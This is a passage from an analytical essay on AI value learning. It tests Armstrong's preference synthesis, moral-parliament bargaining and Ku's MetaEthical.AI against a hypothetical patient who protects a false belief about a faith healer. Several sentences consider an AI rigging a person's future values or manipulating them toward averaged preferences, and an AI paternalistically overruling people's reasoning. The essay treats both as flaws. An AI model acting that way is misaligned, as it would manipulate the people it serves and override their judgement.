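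Ana's two wishes about correction would be consistent if she stopped either trusting the healer or caring about medical evidence, but she would lose something that matters to her. Preference synthesis avoids this loss by keeping both wishes and giving each some weight. But it could also keep any mistakes in them, so Armstrong needs a separate way to remove mistakes.

### Mistakes go and vices stay

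The 2019 agenda removes or qualifies preferences that rest on false beliefs. A preference that starts "trees can think, so..." becomes one that starts "if trees could think, then...". Bad preferences that don't rest on false beliefs stay in, so a bigoted or selfish person gets a bigoted or selfish utility function. Armstrong openly accepts that this function will reflect a person's evil but not their errors.

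He also describes someone who wants to date a particular person because they expect the relationship to make them happy and respected. If they are deluded about this, the AI keeps their wishes for happiness and respect but pushes the person who holds them away from the relationship. Similarly, if Ana wants the healer because she thinks he will clear her infection, the AI should keep her wish to be well and steer her towards the antibiotics.

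Many preferences rest only partly on a mistake. *Being wrong in ethics* analyses one example, a religious believer's longing to sing God's praises in heaven, and assumes for the sake of argument that God does not exist. The believer may value humility and holiness, enjoy the ecstatic feeling of worship, and think that gratitude calls for praise. The humility and the ecstasy involve no error. The gratitude is discarded if the believer can feel it only towards God, but kept if they are grateful in general to those who made them who they are. Holiness may need to be split into further parts. The believer also makes an error by not noticing that the person they imagine in heaven is very different from them, since nobody alive today would enjoy singing praises for more than a few hours.

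The AI could divide Ana's trust into parts in the same way, removing her belief about infections but keeping her gratitude for the healer's past kindness and the comfort she takes in his company. *Being wrong in ethics* warns that a cherished whole can seem better than its components, and favours judging it by the components. But Ana asked for the whole to be left alone, so an AI that keeps only the parts that pass inspection has already done some of what she forbade.

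Ana's prohibition is harder to classify than her trust, because "Do not argue me out of it" is a request and cannot be false. It may still rest on a false belief. If Ana forbids argument because she wrongly thinks the healer's critics are liars, the filter should remove or qualify the prohibition.

In a short post from June 2019, Armstrong describes someone who wants to believe X even if there is strong evidence against it, but would want to give X up if most of their social group turned against it. He uses the example to show that meta-preferences often come with conditions, and does not discuss how the filter would treat it. The filter would probably not catch the wish to believe X. That wish already allows for strong evidence against X, so showing the person such evidence would not expose a mistake. By Armstrong's rules, the wish seems to belong with the bigoted and selfish preferences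 that stay in the synthesis.

*Being wrong in ethics* supports this reading. Its second example is a preference for a world where people spontaneously help each other, based on the mistaken assumption that this would be as efficient as markets. Someone who noticed the flaw and still had the preference would no longer be wrong in the post's sense. The same is true of a follower who says "the evidence is against him, and I want to believe in him anyway", but not of Ana, because she refuses to look at the evidence. The filter could therefore treat the two differently even though they ask for the same protection.

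To find out which of them Ana resembles, the AI would have to learn how she would feel if she saw the flaw. It could ask, "Suppose he cannot clear infections. Would you still want us to leave you alone?" The question is short and does not try to persuade her. Her answer may be weak evidence, though, because people can say almost anything about a supposition they find absurd.

Ana's wish for correction is also conditional, since what she wants to believe depends on the evidence. Armstrong accepts conditional meta-preferences only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, could meet the condition. Without this limit, a wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would allow all the persuasion that one-step hypotheticals exclude. A laboratory result would presumably meet this requirement, but a six-week course on why faith healing can seem to work might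 not, even if nothing shorter would change Ana's mind.

Armstrong would also give more weight to conditional meta-preferences that fit a consistent account of who the person is or wants to be, and less to ad hoc ones. Ana's exemption for one healer looks ad hoc given her usual respect for medical evidence, but much less so given that she has always thought of herself as loyal.

### How the 2018 method handles conflicting endorsements

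In the 2018 method, a value is any statement about preferences that a person might agree with. Each value has a non-negative weight, W, and endorses other values by an amount between −1 and 1, where −1 is full disapproval. No value can endorse itself, so a preference cannot directly add to its own weight, but two values can still endorse or oppose each other.

Armstrong deals with such loops by placing the values in an order. The first value keeps its weight. Each later value starts with its own weight and is then adjusted by the values before it, according to how strong they are and how much they approve of it. With A for the adjusted weight, the rule is:

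A(v) = max(0, W(v) + the sum of A(u) × u's endorsement of v, over every u that comes before v)

The maximum keeps the result from falling below zero. The AI repeats the calculation for every possible order and averages the results, so nobody has to decide which value comes first.

Suppose Ana's trust in the healer has a weight of 0.5, the protection ("do not argue me out of it") has 0.4, and the wish for correction ("correct my medical judgement") has 0.6. Armstrong suggests a scale of 0 to 100, but the scale does not affect the proportions. The protection endorses the trust by +1 and the wish for correction by −1. The wish for correction endorses both the trust and the protection by −1. The trust endorses nothing.

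If the order is protection, correction, trust, the protection stays at 0.4. The wish for correction starts at 0.6 and loses 0.4, which leaves 0.2. The trust starts at 0.5, gains 0.4 from the protection and loses 0.2 to the wish for correction, ending at 0.7. The table gives all six orders.

| Order | Trust | Protection | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, protection, correction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
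| Trust, correction, protection | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Protection, trust, correction | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Protection, correction, trust | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Correction, trust, protection | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correction, protection, trust | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If Ana had never asked for protection, her trust would average 0.25, because it would stay at 0.5 in one order and fall to zero in the other. The protection raises the average to 0.43, still below the original 0.5, so the AI has only partly obeyed her prohibition. If the AI then decided whether to show her the evidence about the healer by weighing the wish for correction against the protection, it would show her, because the wish counts for 0.40 and the protection for 0.20.

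Ana only meant to shield the healer, but the protection has also taken a third of the weight from her wish to be corrected about medicine in general, which she might not want. The AI could avoid this by treating correction about the healer as a separate value. But Armstrong does not say how finely to divide values, and the division can change the answer.

The synthesis would also keep more of an error if the person guarded it fiercely. If the protection had a weight of 0.8, the trust in the healer would rise to 0.62 and the wish for correction would fall to 0.30. Armstrong might accept this, since he wants strong meta-preferences to have a strong influence, but how fiercely someone protects their trust in a healer is no evidence that the healer can cure anybody.

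The exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. Armstrong tells readers uninterested in the mathematics to skip the rule, because it contains no real insight. A commenter on *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggests a different rule. Values would be arranged in levels, and those on each level would count for or against only those on the level below. A value's true weight would be the limit its weight approached as levels were added. If this rule also uses Armstrong's addition and his floor at zero, Ana's wish for correction stays at 0.6 and both the protection and the trust fall to zero. If the protection and the wish for correction each started at 0.5, both would keep switching between 0.5 and 0 as levels were added, so neither would approach a limit. The commenter expected some contradictions to show up this way. So a rule that seems about as reasonable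 as Armstrong's would leave Ana's trust unprotected, or in some cases give no answer.

### Layers in place of averages

The 2019 agenda requires preferences to be ordered so that each meta-preference refers only to those below it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarises the method as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. The ordering avoids loops, but Ana's protection and her wish for correction refer to each other, so each would have to be above the other, which is impossible.

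The agenda gives no numbers for such a case, but under the 2018 arithmetic, the outcome for Ana depends largely on how the layers are arranged. If the wish for correction is on top, the protection and the trust both fall to zero. If the protection is on top, the trust rises to 0.7. If the two share a layer and don't affect each other, their combined effect is −0.2 and the trust ends at 0.3. Armstrong lists self-referential preferences among the agenda's remaining problems. He thinks the formal paradoxes look solvable and worries more about people's tendency to reject values imposed on them.

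People can also have preferences about the method. In the 2018 version, a person's values can include support for other methods of combining values, and the final result is a weighted mixture of what those methods produce. Armstrong doubts that many people have strong views about this, and bets that those who do will mostly want to favour a particular value. Ana would be an example if she preferred whichever method was most favourable to her trust.

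The 2019 agenda rules out the most direct way of doing this, because it lets a meta-preference change how the synthesis works but not specify the final result. For example, it allows "simple preferences should get extra weight" but not "the result should be simple". Ana therefore could not require her trust to prevail. She could still ask for extra weight for all her long-standing loyalties, which sounds like a general principle but has much the same effect.

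Armstrong hopes that the many free choices in the synthesis will not matter much, because any sensible version should avoid disaster. They matter a great deal for Ana's trust, since the layered versions alone range from 0 to 0.7. They may matter less for her survival, because her wish to live is also in the sum, and for most people it would outweigh everything in the table. This would fail for someone who preferred death to treatment by a doctor.

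### Protections that are likely to fade

The 2018 method uses expected future weights, whereas the weights so far have stood for how strongly Ana holds each value today. For each possible future, the AI averages the strength of a value over time, counting each day, say, 99.9% as much as the day before. It then averages across the futures, weighted by their probability. At this discount rate, a protection that Ana dropped after a year would get about 31% of the weight it would have if she kept it permanently at the same strength. It would have to last nearly two years to get half.

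Armstrong introduced this for values that people have not yet thought about, but it also covers changes that an AI can predict. He describes someone strongly committed to slimming who will soon give up because it is unpleasant. The AI gives the commitment a low weight despite its present strength. He compares this to a loss of faith, which is closer to Ana's case. If the AI expected her protection to vanish almost at once in half of the futures and to last in the other half, it would give the protection a starting weight of 0.2. With her other starting weights unchanged, her trust would average 0.33.

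The futures can be hypothetical, or even impossible. Armstrong suggests imagining that a person miraculously becomes slim without getting any of the benefits they hoped for, to find out whether they wanted slimness itself or the benefits. The AI could similarly imagine one future in which Ana recovers without the healer and another in which she keeps him and stays ill, and compare how satisfied she is in each.

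The weakness of this approach is that the AI's behaviour affects the futures it uses as evidence. It could make Ana's protection fade by confronting her with one failed cure after another, or preserve it by keeping doctors away from her. In either case, the AI would be creating the value it claimed to have found. Armstrong shows how easily this can happen with a person who has no opinion yet about liposuction. They turn against it if the description they hear begins with lazy people cheating, but come to favour it if the description begins with efficient people optimising.

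Armstrong therefore counts only futures in which the person has a relevant opinion and has developed it "naturally", without undue influence from the AI. He calls the exact definition vitally important but leaves it for later work. This condition would be difficult to apply to Ana. The healer's followers may keep the evidence from her, and her daughter may bring a doctor home. Both are ordinary human influences. If the AI excludes everyone who pressures her, it excludes the people who most often talk others out of mistakes. Otherwise, it has to estimate how much of each kind of pressure she would naturally meet.

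Averaging the futures also means that the AI serves a half-strength version of Ana's protection that she never holds, since she will live in only one future, where the protection is either strong or gone. Armstrong notices this problem and adds that people may want to agree with the values the AI works out for them. An AI trying to satisfy that wish would have a reason to manipulate them towards the average.

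The 2019 agenda relies less on the future. It aims to synthesise a person's preferences at one time, or perhaps over a period around it. Armstrong says that a short period risks giving too much weight to momentary urges, while a long one leaves more room for manipulation or drift. Staying close to one time gives the AI less opportunity to rig the result, but it also means that a protection Ana would drop next year might count in full today.

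### The danger of fixing errors in place

Armstrong wants a utility function because it is stable. He expects people to gain more control over their own minds and soon settle into fixed preferences, and he would rather start from an adequate set than let people drift into a random one. But stability is a drawback if the synthesis has kept a mistake. An AI that fixed Ana's utility function today would keep giving weight to her trust past the point when she might have outgrown it.

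A commenter on Armstrong's March 2019 post thinks that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible, and that the scheme might lock in the values that follow from them before anyone understands what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad. The commenter thinks that preventing a terrible outcome may require "metaphilosophical paternalism", meaning that the AI would sometimes have to overrule people's own ideas about how to reason. The commenter would be less concerned about synthesizing William MacAskill's preferences, but still sees a problem, because MacAskill wants to discover his values by doing philosophy, and an AI that followed this wish would have to learn how to do philosophy too.

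Armstrong replies that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences. This would not weaken Ana's trust, because her wish for correction is also a meta-preference. If the AI halved the weights of the protection and the wish for correction, her trust would rise from 0.43 to 0.45. If it removed both, her trust would return to 0.5. Giving preferences more weight would still help with her treatment, because her wish to be well is an ordinary preference.

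He also acknowledges that ignorant but confident meta-preferences are a problem, and says he is writing about how to avoid them. Ana's prohibition fits that description well. The false-belief filter lets the AI judge whether she is ignorant of medical facts by a standard that doesn't depend on her approval, but it provides no standard for judging a person who knows the evidence and wants to believe against it.

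The commenter is right that Armstrong has no reliable defence against making such an error permanent. But paternalism would need one too, since whoever overrules Ana's way of reasoning could be just as confident and wrong. The commenter hopes for an account of good philosophical reasoning that most philosophically sophisticated people would find clearly right. Failing that, the commenter hopes global coordination will prevent competition from locking values in early. Delaying that lock-in would suit Ana's case, because an infection can be treated without settling her values for good.

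### From synthesis to extrapolation

By September 2022, Armstrong had made the agenda part of his work on concept extrapolation at a company called Aligned AI. Concept extrapolation means extending an idea that an AI learned in familiar conditions to conditions where the idea no longer clearly applies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an early experiment with pictures of smiling people that have the word "happy" written on them. When the AI is given pictures where the expression and the word don't match, it has to produce more than one candidate for what it was supposed to be tracking. Armstrong has described the broader aim as having an AI "construct values that are reasonable extensions of human values", rather than aligning it to people's actual but idealised values.

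Human meta-preferences still count, because an AI might score the possible extensions of a value by their simplicity, whether they reverse for no reason, and how well they fit people's estimated meta-preferences. Armstrong says the AI could extend ordinary values first and then fit them to the meta-preferences, or do the reverse, and that nobody really knows which of the available approaches is better. He expects experiments to be more informative than theory. The research agenda was numbered 0.9, and no finished version seems to have appeared by October 2026. No one appears to have tried the synthesis on a real person with a protected belief.

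Armstrong told AXRP that producing good candidates is a bigger challenge than choosing among them. This is plausible for strange futures in which nobody knows what human values would mean. But Ana's candidates are familiar, since she may want health, loyalty or both, and the difficulty is choosing among them. Armstrong's provisional answer is a conservative mixture in which each value has diminishing returns, so that no important value loses out completely. He concedes that this does not really work for strictly opposed values. Ana can have both the antibiotics and the healer's company, so a mixture could serve her well. But it offers little help in deciding whether the AI should show her the evidence about the healer, since the AI must either show it or withhold it.

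## How a moral parliament represents a protected error

A weighted sum has trouble with a yes-or-no question, such as whether to show Ana the evidence about the healer. In a moral parliament, delegates can at least trade votes on that question for votes on another. Bostrom proposed the idea in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) for people who do not know which moral theory is correct. He and Toby Ord had found tricks that worked in a few special cases, but their general answer was the parliament, a metaphor that Bostrom thought was roughly right but not literally correct. The discussion of Ana that follows is inference.

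### Delegates who think they are in a lottery

A theory that you think is 40% likely to be correct gets 40 of the parliament's 100 seats, and the delegates decide what you should do.

Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom avoids this by having the delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord call the supposed rule proportional chances voting and tentatively recommend it. Because the delegates believe in this rule, even a large majority has reason to fear a small minority and to look for an option that both can accept. A real lottery would create the same incentive, but it would sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate opposed. The delegates must therefore never find out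 how the votes are really counted. This means the model itself relies on a protected error, which is harmless because the delegates are imaginary.

Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a view that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts both, and 20% in a flat ban on pork. She would order the pie if she followed the theory she thinks most likely, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which many delegates would not put first but none strongly opposes.

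Trading also lets a small delegation win on the issues that matter most to it. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism lives selfishly but donates part of their income to research on existential risks.

A fair division of resources would achieve less than a bargain between delegates. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) illustrates this with Jane, a donor who gives equal credence to a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out. Malaria nets are better than nothing under both theories, so delegates who could make a deal would spend all the money on nets. Ana's conflicting commitments may also have different priorities, which would give her delegates something to trade.

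### What gets a seat

In the original proposal, only moral theories have seats. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, defines a normative theory as a function that ranks the options in every possible decision by how choiceworthy they are, all things considered. Ana's belief that the healer can clear infections is a medical claim that doesn't rank options, so it gets no seat, however fiercely she guards it. Her habit of discounting evidence doesn't get a seat either.

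However, a theory can approve of the habit. Ana might find it plausible that people owe loyalty to those who have cared for them and should not test them. This is a moral view, so it gets delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Bostrom gives delegates even to egoism, so the standard for inclusion is not high.

Ana's bias can then affect the size of the delegation. She may reason that heaven must favour a man who cures the sick, so his teaching about loyalty is probably true. Her mistake about infections has then raised her credence in his ethics, and the model does not correct this. MacAskill treats credences as the decision-maker's own partial beliefs and requires them to obey the laws of probability. Ana's credences can meet that requirement and still be badly wrong. Newberry and Ord also take the credences as given.

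Even if the bias had no delegates of its own, it could do harm through the facts that the other delegates use. Kaczmarek and colleagues want advice that is sensitive to a person's false and incomplete beliefs. But a delegate who cares only about Ana's health, and who shares her belief that the healer cures infections, will vote for the healer. For the parliament to help her, an AI would have to brief the delegates on the best medical evidence, even if Ana never saw it. This would keep to the letter of her prohibition, since nobody would be arguing with her, but it would set her belief aside.

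People sometimes also use the metaphor for a parliament of one person's commitments, in which Ana's trust and her respect for medicine would each have delegates according to their strength. This would resemble Armstrong's synthesis, with bargaining instead of addition, and it would give a protected bias a seat directly. Sotala (2017), in *The parliamentary model as the correct ethical model*, moves towards this version by treating the parliament as the correct ethics itself, not just as a way to handle uncertainty about which ethics is correct. If there is no further truth for the credences to match, it is harder to call any distribution of seats mistaken.

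The other kind is a parliament of people, which is closer to what much AI research needs. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to list everyone involved, propose possible solutions, and simulate a negotiation between them. The model must treat the outcome as the moral answer and ignore any other notion of morality it has learned. Ana would take part along with her doctor, her daughter and the healer, and would not need a moral theory to back her wish. But the prompt describes the bargainers as rational actors, and a fully rational Ana might drop the wish before the negotiation began.

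### Correcting credences first

The other proposals could correct Ana's credences before seats were assigned. Coherent extrapolated volition would correct them the most, by using how plausible she would find the healer's ethics if she knew more and thought faster, provided that her prohibition did not keep the facts out of the extrapolation. Armstrong's false-belief filter would remove only the support that rests on her mistake about infections.

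*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), a recent paper on AI alignment, adjusts credences within the model itself. Szabo and Modgil treat the credence in a theory as a proxy for the share of a group that supports the theory, then change that credence to suit the circumstances. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that may keep many diabetics alive. The utilitarian choice depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot has no time to work out. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for saving the insulin, which lowers its credence for that action but not for saving the patient.

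An AI could similarly give the healer's ethics less influence over how to treat infections, where those ethics depend on bad predictions, and leave their influence on questions of loyalty unchanged. This would go beyond Szabo and Modgil's method, which adjusts for features of the situation, such as limited computing time or novelty, and not for bias in the people who hold a theory.

The adjustments can also select an action that every theory ranks below another. For example, one theory might score two actions 10 and 9, and a second theory might score them 2 and 1, so that both prefer the first action. If the first theory has 10% credence for the first action and 50% for the second, and the second theory has the remainder, the weighted scores are 2.8 and 5, and the second action wins. Szabo and Modgil regard such reversals as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds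 within every group disappears or reverses in the total. They do not think the reversals are necessarily undesirable. For Ana, though, it would be hard to justify a treatment that both her faith and her medical ethics ranked lower.

### A bargain over the evidence

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the metaphor precise by replacing the voting with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard method from economics. Every outcome has a score under each theory, and so does a fallback, which represents what happens if the delegates fail to agree. For each outcome, the method takes the gain over the fallback under each theory, raises it to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiplies the results. It then selects the outcome with the largest product.

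Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana has 40% credence in an ethic of faithfulness and 60% in an ethic that puts health and truth first. Each delegation has 10 points to divide. The faith delegates put 8 on the AI not showing her the evidence and 2 on it not giving her antibiotics. The medical delegates put 3 on showing her the evidence and 7 on giving her antibiotics. Suppose also that Ana would take antibiotics if the AI offered them, so her treatment does not depend on her seeing the evidence first.

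| What the AI does | Faith | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds both | 10 | 0 |
| Gives antibiotics, withholds the evidence | 8 | 7 |
| Shows the evidence, withholds antibiotics | 2 | 3 |
| Gives antibiotics and shows the evidence | 0 | 10 |

One possible fallback is a random dictator, a delegation drawn by lot, in proportion to credence, that decides everything. The faith delegates would then expect 4 points and the medical delegates 6. Both would prefer the deal in which Ana gets antibiotics and does not see the evidence, which gives them 8 and 7 points respectively. But the medical delegates gain only 1 point from this deal, while the faith delegates gain 4, so the medical delegates can ask for more.

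The AI can give them more by showing Ana the evidence with some probability q. Faith's gain over the fallback is then 4 − 8q, and medicine's is 1 + 3q. The method looks for the q that maximises

(4 − 8q)^0.4 × (1 + 3q)^0.6

and the answer is 1/6. Ana gets antibiotics for certain, and the AI shows her the evidence with a probability of one in six. Faith ends with 6.67 points and medicine with 7.5.

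The bargain leaves Ana's error mostly protected from correction but removes the danger to her health, and the medical delegates don't have to pretend that the healer can cure her. This seems a better way to live with someone who will not discuss her error than either obeying or overruling her.

The bargain works because the two sides care about different things. If the faith delegates put 2 points on the evidence and 8 on refusing antibiotics, the AI would always show Ana the evidence but give her antibiotics with only about a 47% probability. The evidence might lead her to ask for them, but the bargain would not ensure that she does.

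The result also depends on her credences, and an uncorrected mistake can provide much of its own protection by raising her credence in the faith. Suppose that 15 of the faith's 40 percentage points depend on her belief that the healer cures infections, and that the AI removes those points before assigning seats. With the original stakes, lowering her credence in the faith from 40% to 25% raises the probability of showing her the evidence from 17% to 56%. At 50% credence, the AI would never show it to her.

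In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates might reach a simpler deal. Because they expect a lottery to decide the vote, they would all prefer giving Ana antibiotics without the evidence to risking the draw, so they could all vote for it. If the talks broke down, the 60 medical delegates would win the vote, and the AI would give Ana both the drug and the evidence. The faith delegates have bargaining power only because the majority wrongly believes the lottery is real.

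The one-in-six chance is the least attractive part of the formal bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt criticise this feature with the example of James, who is unsure whether to support a charity for the poor or one for animals. Their model can recommend splitting his money, but it rates giving all of it to one charity, chosen at random with suitable odds, as equally good. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to flip a coin. Ana's delegates could look for a better compromise, since Newberry and Ord allow them to propose new options. For example, the AI might tell her only that evidence exists and where to find it, which both sides might prefer to a roll of a die.

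### Where the talks start

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, because the bargaining is only a metaphor. They list several possible fallbacks but don't choose one. In Ana's case, the choice of fallback matters more than the credences. The table keeps the original stakes and changes only the fallback.

| Fallback | Faith and medicine at the fallback | Result |
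|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 4 and 6 | Antibiotics; a one-in-six chance that the AI shows the evidence |
| The worst score for each side | 0 and 0 | Antibiotics; the AI withholds the evidence |
| Leaving Ana as she is | 10 and 0 | No antibiotics; the AI withholds the evidence |
| Ordinary medical practice | 0 and 10 | Antibiotics; the AI shows the evidence |

A fallback of doing nothing, which is on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's list, would tend to favour protected errors, even though it may look like the most neutral choice. Anyone who protects an error successfully has made it part of the status quo. Ana is already with the healer and protected from the evidence, so the faith delegates have everything they want and can refuse any change. If the fallback were ordinary medical practice, the medical delegates would have the same power.

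Kaczmarek and colleagues have a more principled fallback for decisions about money. Each theory's delegate gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, and can use it freely unless the delegates agree on something better. If Ana were giving away her savings, 40% might go to the healer's hall and 60% to a clinic. A course of antibiotics is much harder to divide, because taking 60% of it might break the healer's rule and still not clear the infection.

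A similar problem occurs in an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, in which a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. One theory counts all the animals equally, and another counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Splitting the bricks between the shafts would kill all the animals, the worst outcome under both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore reject a literal division and treat indivisible choices separately. The random dictator avoids such absurd mixtures, which is a good reason to prefer it for Ana, but it is not the only reasonable fallback.

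### Large stakes and false ones

The main rival to the parliament is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This method multiplies each theory's scores by its credence, adds them up, and chooses the option with the highest total. With the scores above, it would give Ana antibiotics and withhold the evidence, for a total of 7.4. But it needs a common scale for the two theories. If the faith delegates could claim that each of their points was worth ten of medicine's, because her soul was at risk, the highest-scoring option would be to withhold the antibiotics too.

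A theory that assigns enormous stakes to a decision can dominate it, even if the person thinks the theory is almost certainly false. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to fund malaria nets but gives a tiny probability to a religion according to which another charity saves souls from eternal damnation. On their account, the size of the stakes makes no difference, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every Nash product by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Ana's bargain would be the same if the faith delegates multiplied all their scores by a thousand.

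This protection has limits. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very low credence can still win if the fallback is terrible for its opponents. Suppose that the delegates discuss only the antibiotics and that the faith has 1% credence. Suppose also that a breakdown in the talks would be no worse for the faith's delegates than the drug, but would be worse for the medical delegates than leaving the infection untreated, by 100 times the difference between treating it and not. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, the medical delegates would give in to avoid a breakdown, and the AI would withhold the drug.

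The faith delegates can also gain by overstating how many points they put on what they intend to give up. If they claimed 5 points on the evidence and 5 on the drug, accepting antibiotics would look like a large sacrifice, and the medicine delegates would let them keep the evidence from Ana entirely. Their true score would rise from 6.67 to 8. Exaggerating what they most want doesn't help them. If they claimed 9 points on the evidence and 1 on the drug, the deal would look more generous to them than it is, and the probability of showing Ana the evidence would rise to one in five.

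The medical delegates face the same temptation. If they alone claimed 5 points on each issue, the AI would show the evidence with 38% probability, and their true score would rise from 7.5 to 8.14. If both sides did this, their priorities would look identical, so they would seem to have nothing to trade. The fallback would then apply, with its 40% chance that Ana gets no antibiotics.

Newberry and Ord point out that we can avoid such problems by assuming that the imaginary delegates aren't cunning. However, an AI would probably have to get the scores partly from Ana. She might sincerely say that taking the drug would be a terrible betrayal, even though she would hardly mind once she had taken it.

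Some commitments have no scores. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which give no measure of how much worse it is to break one than another. Ana's faith might forbid listening to the healer's critics. A one-in-six chance of hearing them could then be as unacceptable as being certain to hear them, and the 8 points in the example would misrepresent her view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model requires every theory to rank gambles in the standard way, which they admit is a little awkward.

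Makins suggests asking how much the person would desire each option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. The proposal is meant to repair expected choiceworthiness, but it could also supply scores for the bargain. It would give numbers to commitments that lack them, and Ana's desires would limit how large the stakes could be. But the scores would also reflect her attachment to the healer, so a bias with no seat in the parliament could still affect the scores on both sides.

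An AI could avoid bargaining over stakes by ranking the theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that ranks moral theories so that any consideration from a higher theory takes priority over every consideration from a lower one. If medicine ranked first, Ana would get the drug and see the evidence, and her 40% credence in the faith would have no effect. A ranking is simple and removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it also rules out the trade that made the parliament attractive for her.

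### Whether delegates may protect their own seats

The bargain over Ana also depends on the delegates discussing the drug and the evidence together. In separate talks, they would have nothing to trade, and the bargaining model would give each side its proportional chance. There would be a 60% chance that Ana gets antibiotics and a 60% chance that the AI shows her the evidence. Both delegations would do worse than in the joint bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a problem of small worlds, because the answer changes with how much of a person's life the model includes. This was one reason they tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness in 2019. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they say that which approach is better is an open question.

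Newberry and Ord also note that narrow decisions can add up to a course of action that is worse than another according to every theory, while a single bargain over a whole life would be too complex to give practical guidance. They recommend using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament, and leave open how to set motions and when to repeal policies.

These gaps matter for a protected error because the faith delegates might propose a motion that nobody ever show Ana the evidence. If she saw it, her credence in the healer's ethics might fall and those delegates would lose seats, so the parliament would in effect be voting on whether its own membership could change. The published rules let delegates trade votes and introduce new options, and do not clearly exclude such a motion. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* lists as an open question whether internal bargaining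 can account for the value of moral information. Delegates who want to keep their seats may well see information as a threat, even if it would make the person wiser.

A rule against such motions would be easy to justify. The number of seats is supposed to reflect how plausible Ana finds each theory, and it would stop doing so if past bargains controlled what she could learn. But the rule would deny her faith delegates the main thing they want, without letting them bargain for it. It would also need an exception for reasonable refusals to learn something, such as avoiding a random number that might distort her judgement.

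A milder rule would let each deal lapse when the parliament next met. The AI would then draw again at every new infection, and after four bargains like the first, Ana would be more likely than not to have seen the evidence. The faith delegates would therefore push for a single deal covering her whole life. That deal would fix the seats by what Ana believes today, including her mistake about infections, and Yudkowsky's worry that compromise is hard to remove once it is a rule would apply to it.

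## How June Ku's proposal uses a person's own decision criteria

A moral parliament assigns seats according to Ana's credences, even where a mistake has raised them. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI also combines many views, but they are those of possible future versions of Ana, and a version gains influence by meeting Ana's own standards for deciding what to value. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduced the proposal, which Ku wrote as computer code. The code assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. One online exchange with Ku comes close to Ana's case, but everything said here about how the proposal applies to her is inferred.

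### Reading the criteria from the brain

The AI first looks for the decision algorithm that best explains how Ana's brain works. The algorithm describes her in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices instead of neurons, and it has to match the brain's causal workings. If the AI takes any state of her brain, lets the brain run, and translates the result into a decision, it must get the same decision as if it had translated the starting state first and then run the algorithm.

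Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), adds that the algorithm should compress the brain's workings into a much shorter description while explaining as much as possible. Its beliefs should also be consistent with the laws of probability, and it should pursue its aims effectively. This last requirement counts against the reading that Ana always acts against her own wishes, a reading her behaviour alone could not rule out.

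Ku's algorithm includes a first-order utility function, which guides decisions about what to do, and higher-order utility functions, which guide decisions about what to value or how to decide. Ana uses her first-order function when she goes to the healer instead of the clinic. She would use her higher-order functions to decide whether a laboratory result should change how much she trusts him. Ku calls the standards behind this second kind of decision higher-order decision criteria.

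These criteria resemble Armstrong's meta-preferences, but Ku gives less authority to what people say they want. In Ku's view, conscious desires and first-order views matter little unless they meet the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reflect. Ana may say that nobody should argue her out of her trust, but saying so does not make that rule one of her criteria. If a neighbour recommends a different healer and Ana asks how many of that healer's patients recovered, she may be judging healers by their results, whatever she says about loyalty.

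### Possible futures as delegates

Ku first tried to extract people's criteria and apply them directly, but came to think that the brain is too messy for this. The AI instead simulates all the ways in which Ana might continue from her present state. In some of these continuations she sees the evidence about the healer, and in others she never does. Each continuation has its own utility function, and three factors determine how much it counts:

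- optimality, or how well the continuation's decisions about what to value satisfy Ana's higher-order criteria;
- agential identity, or how far she has avoided changes in value that have nothing to do with those criteria;
- likelihood, or how probable the continuation is.

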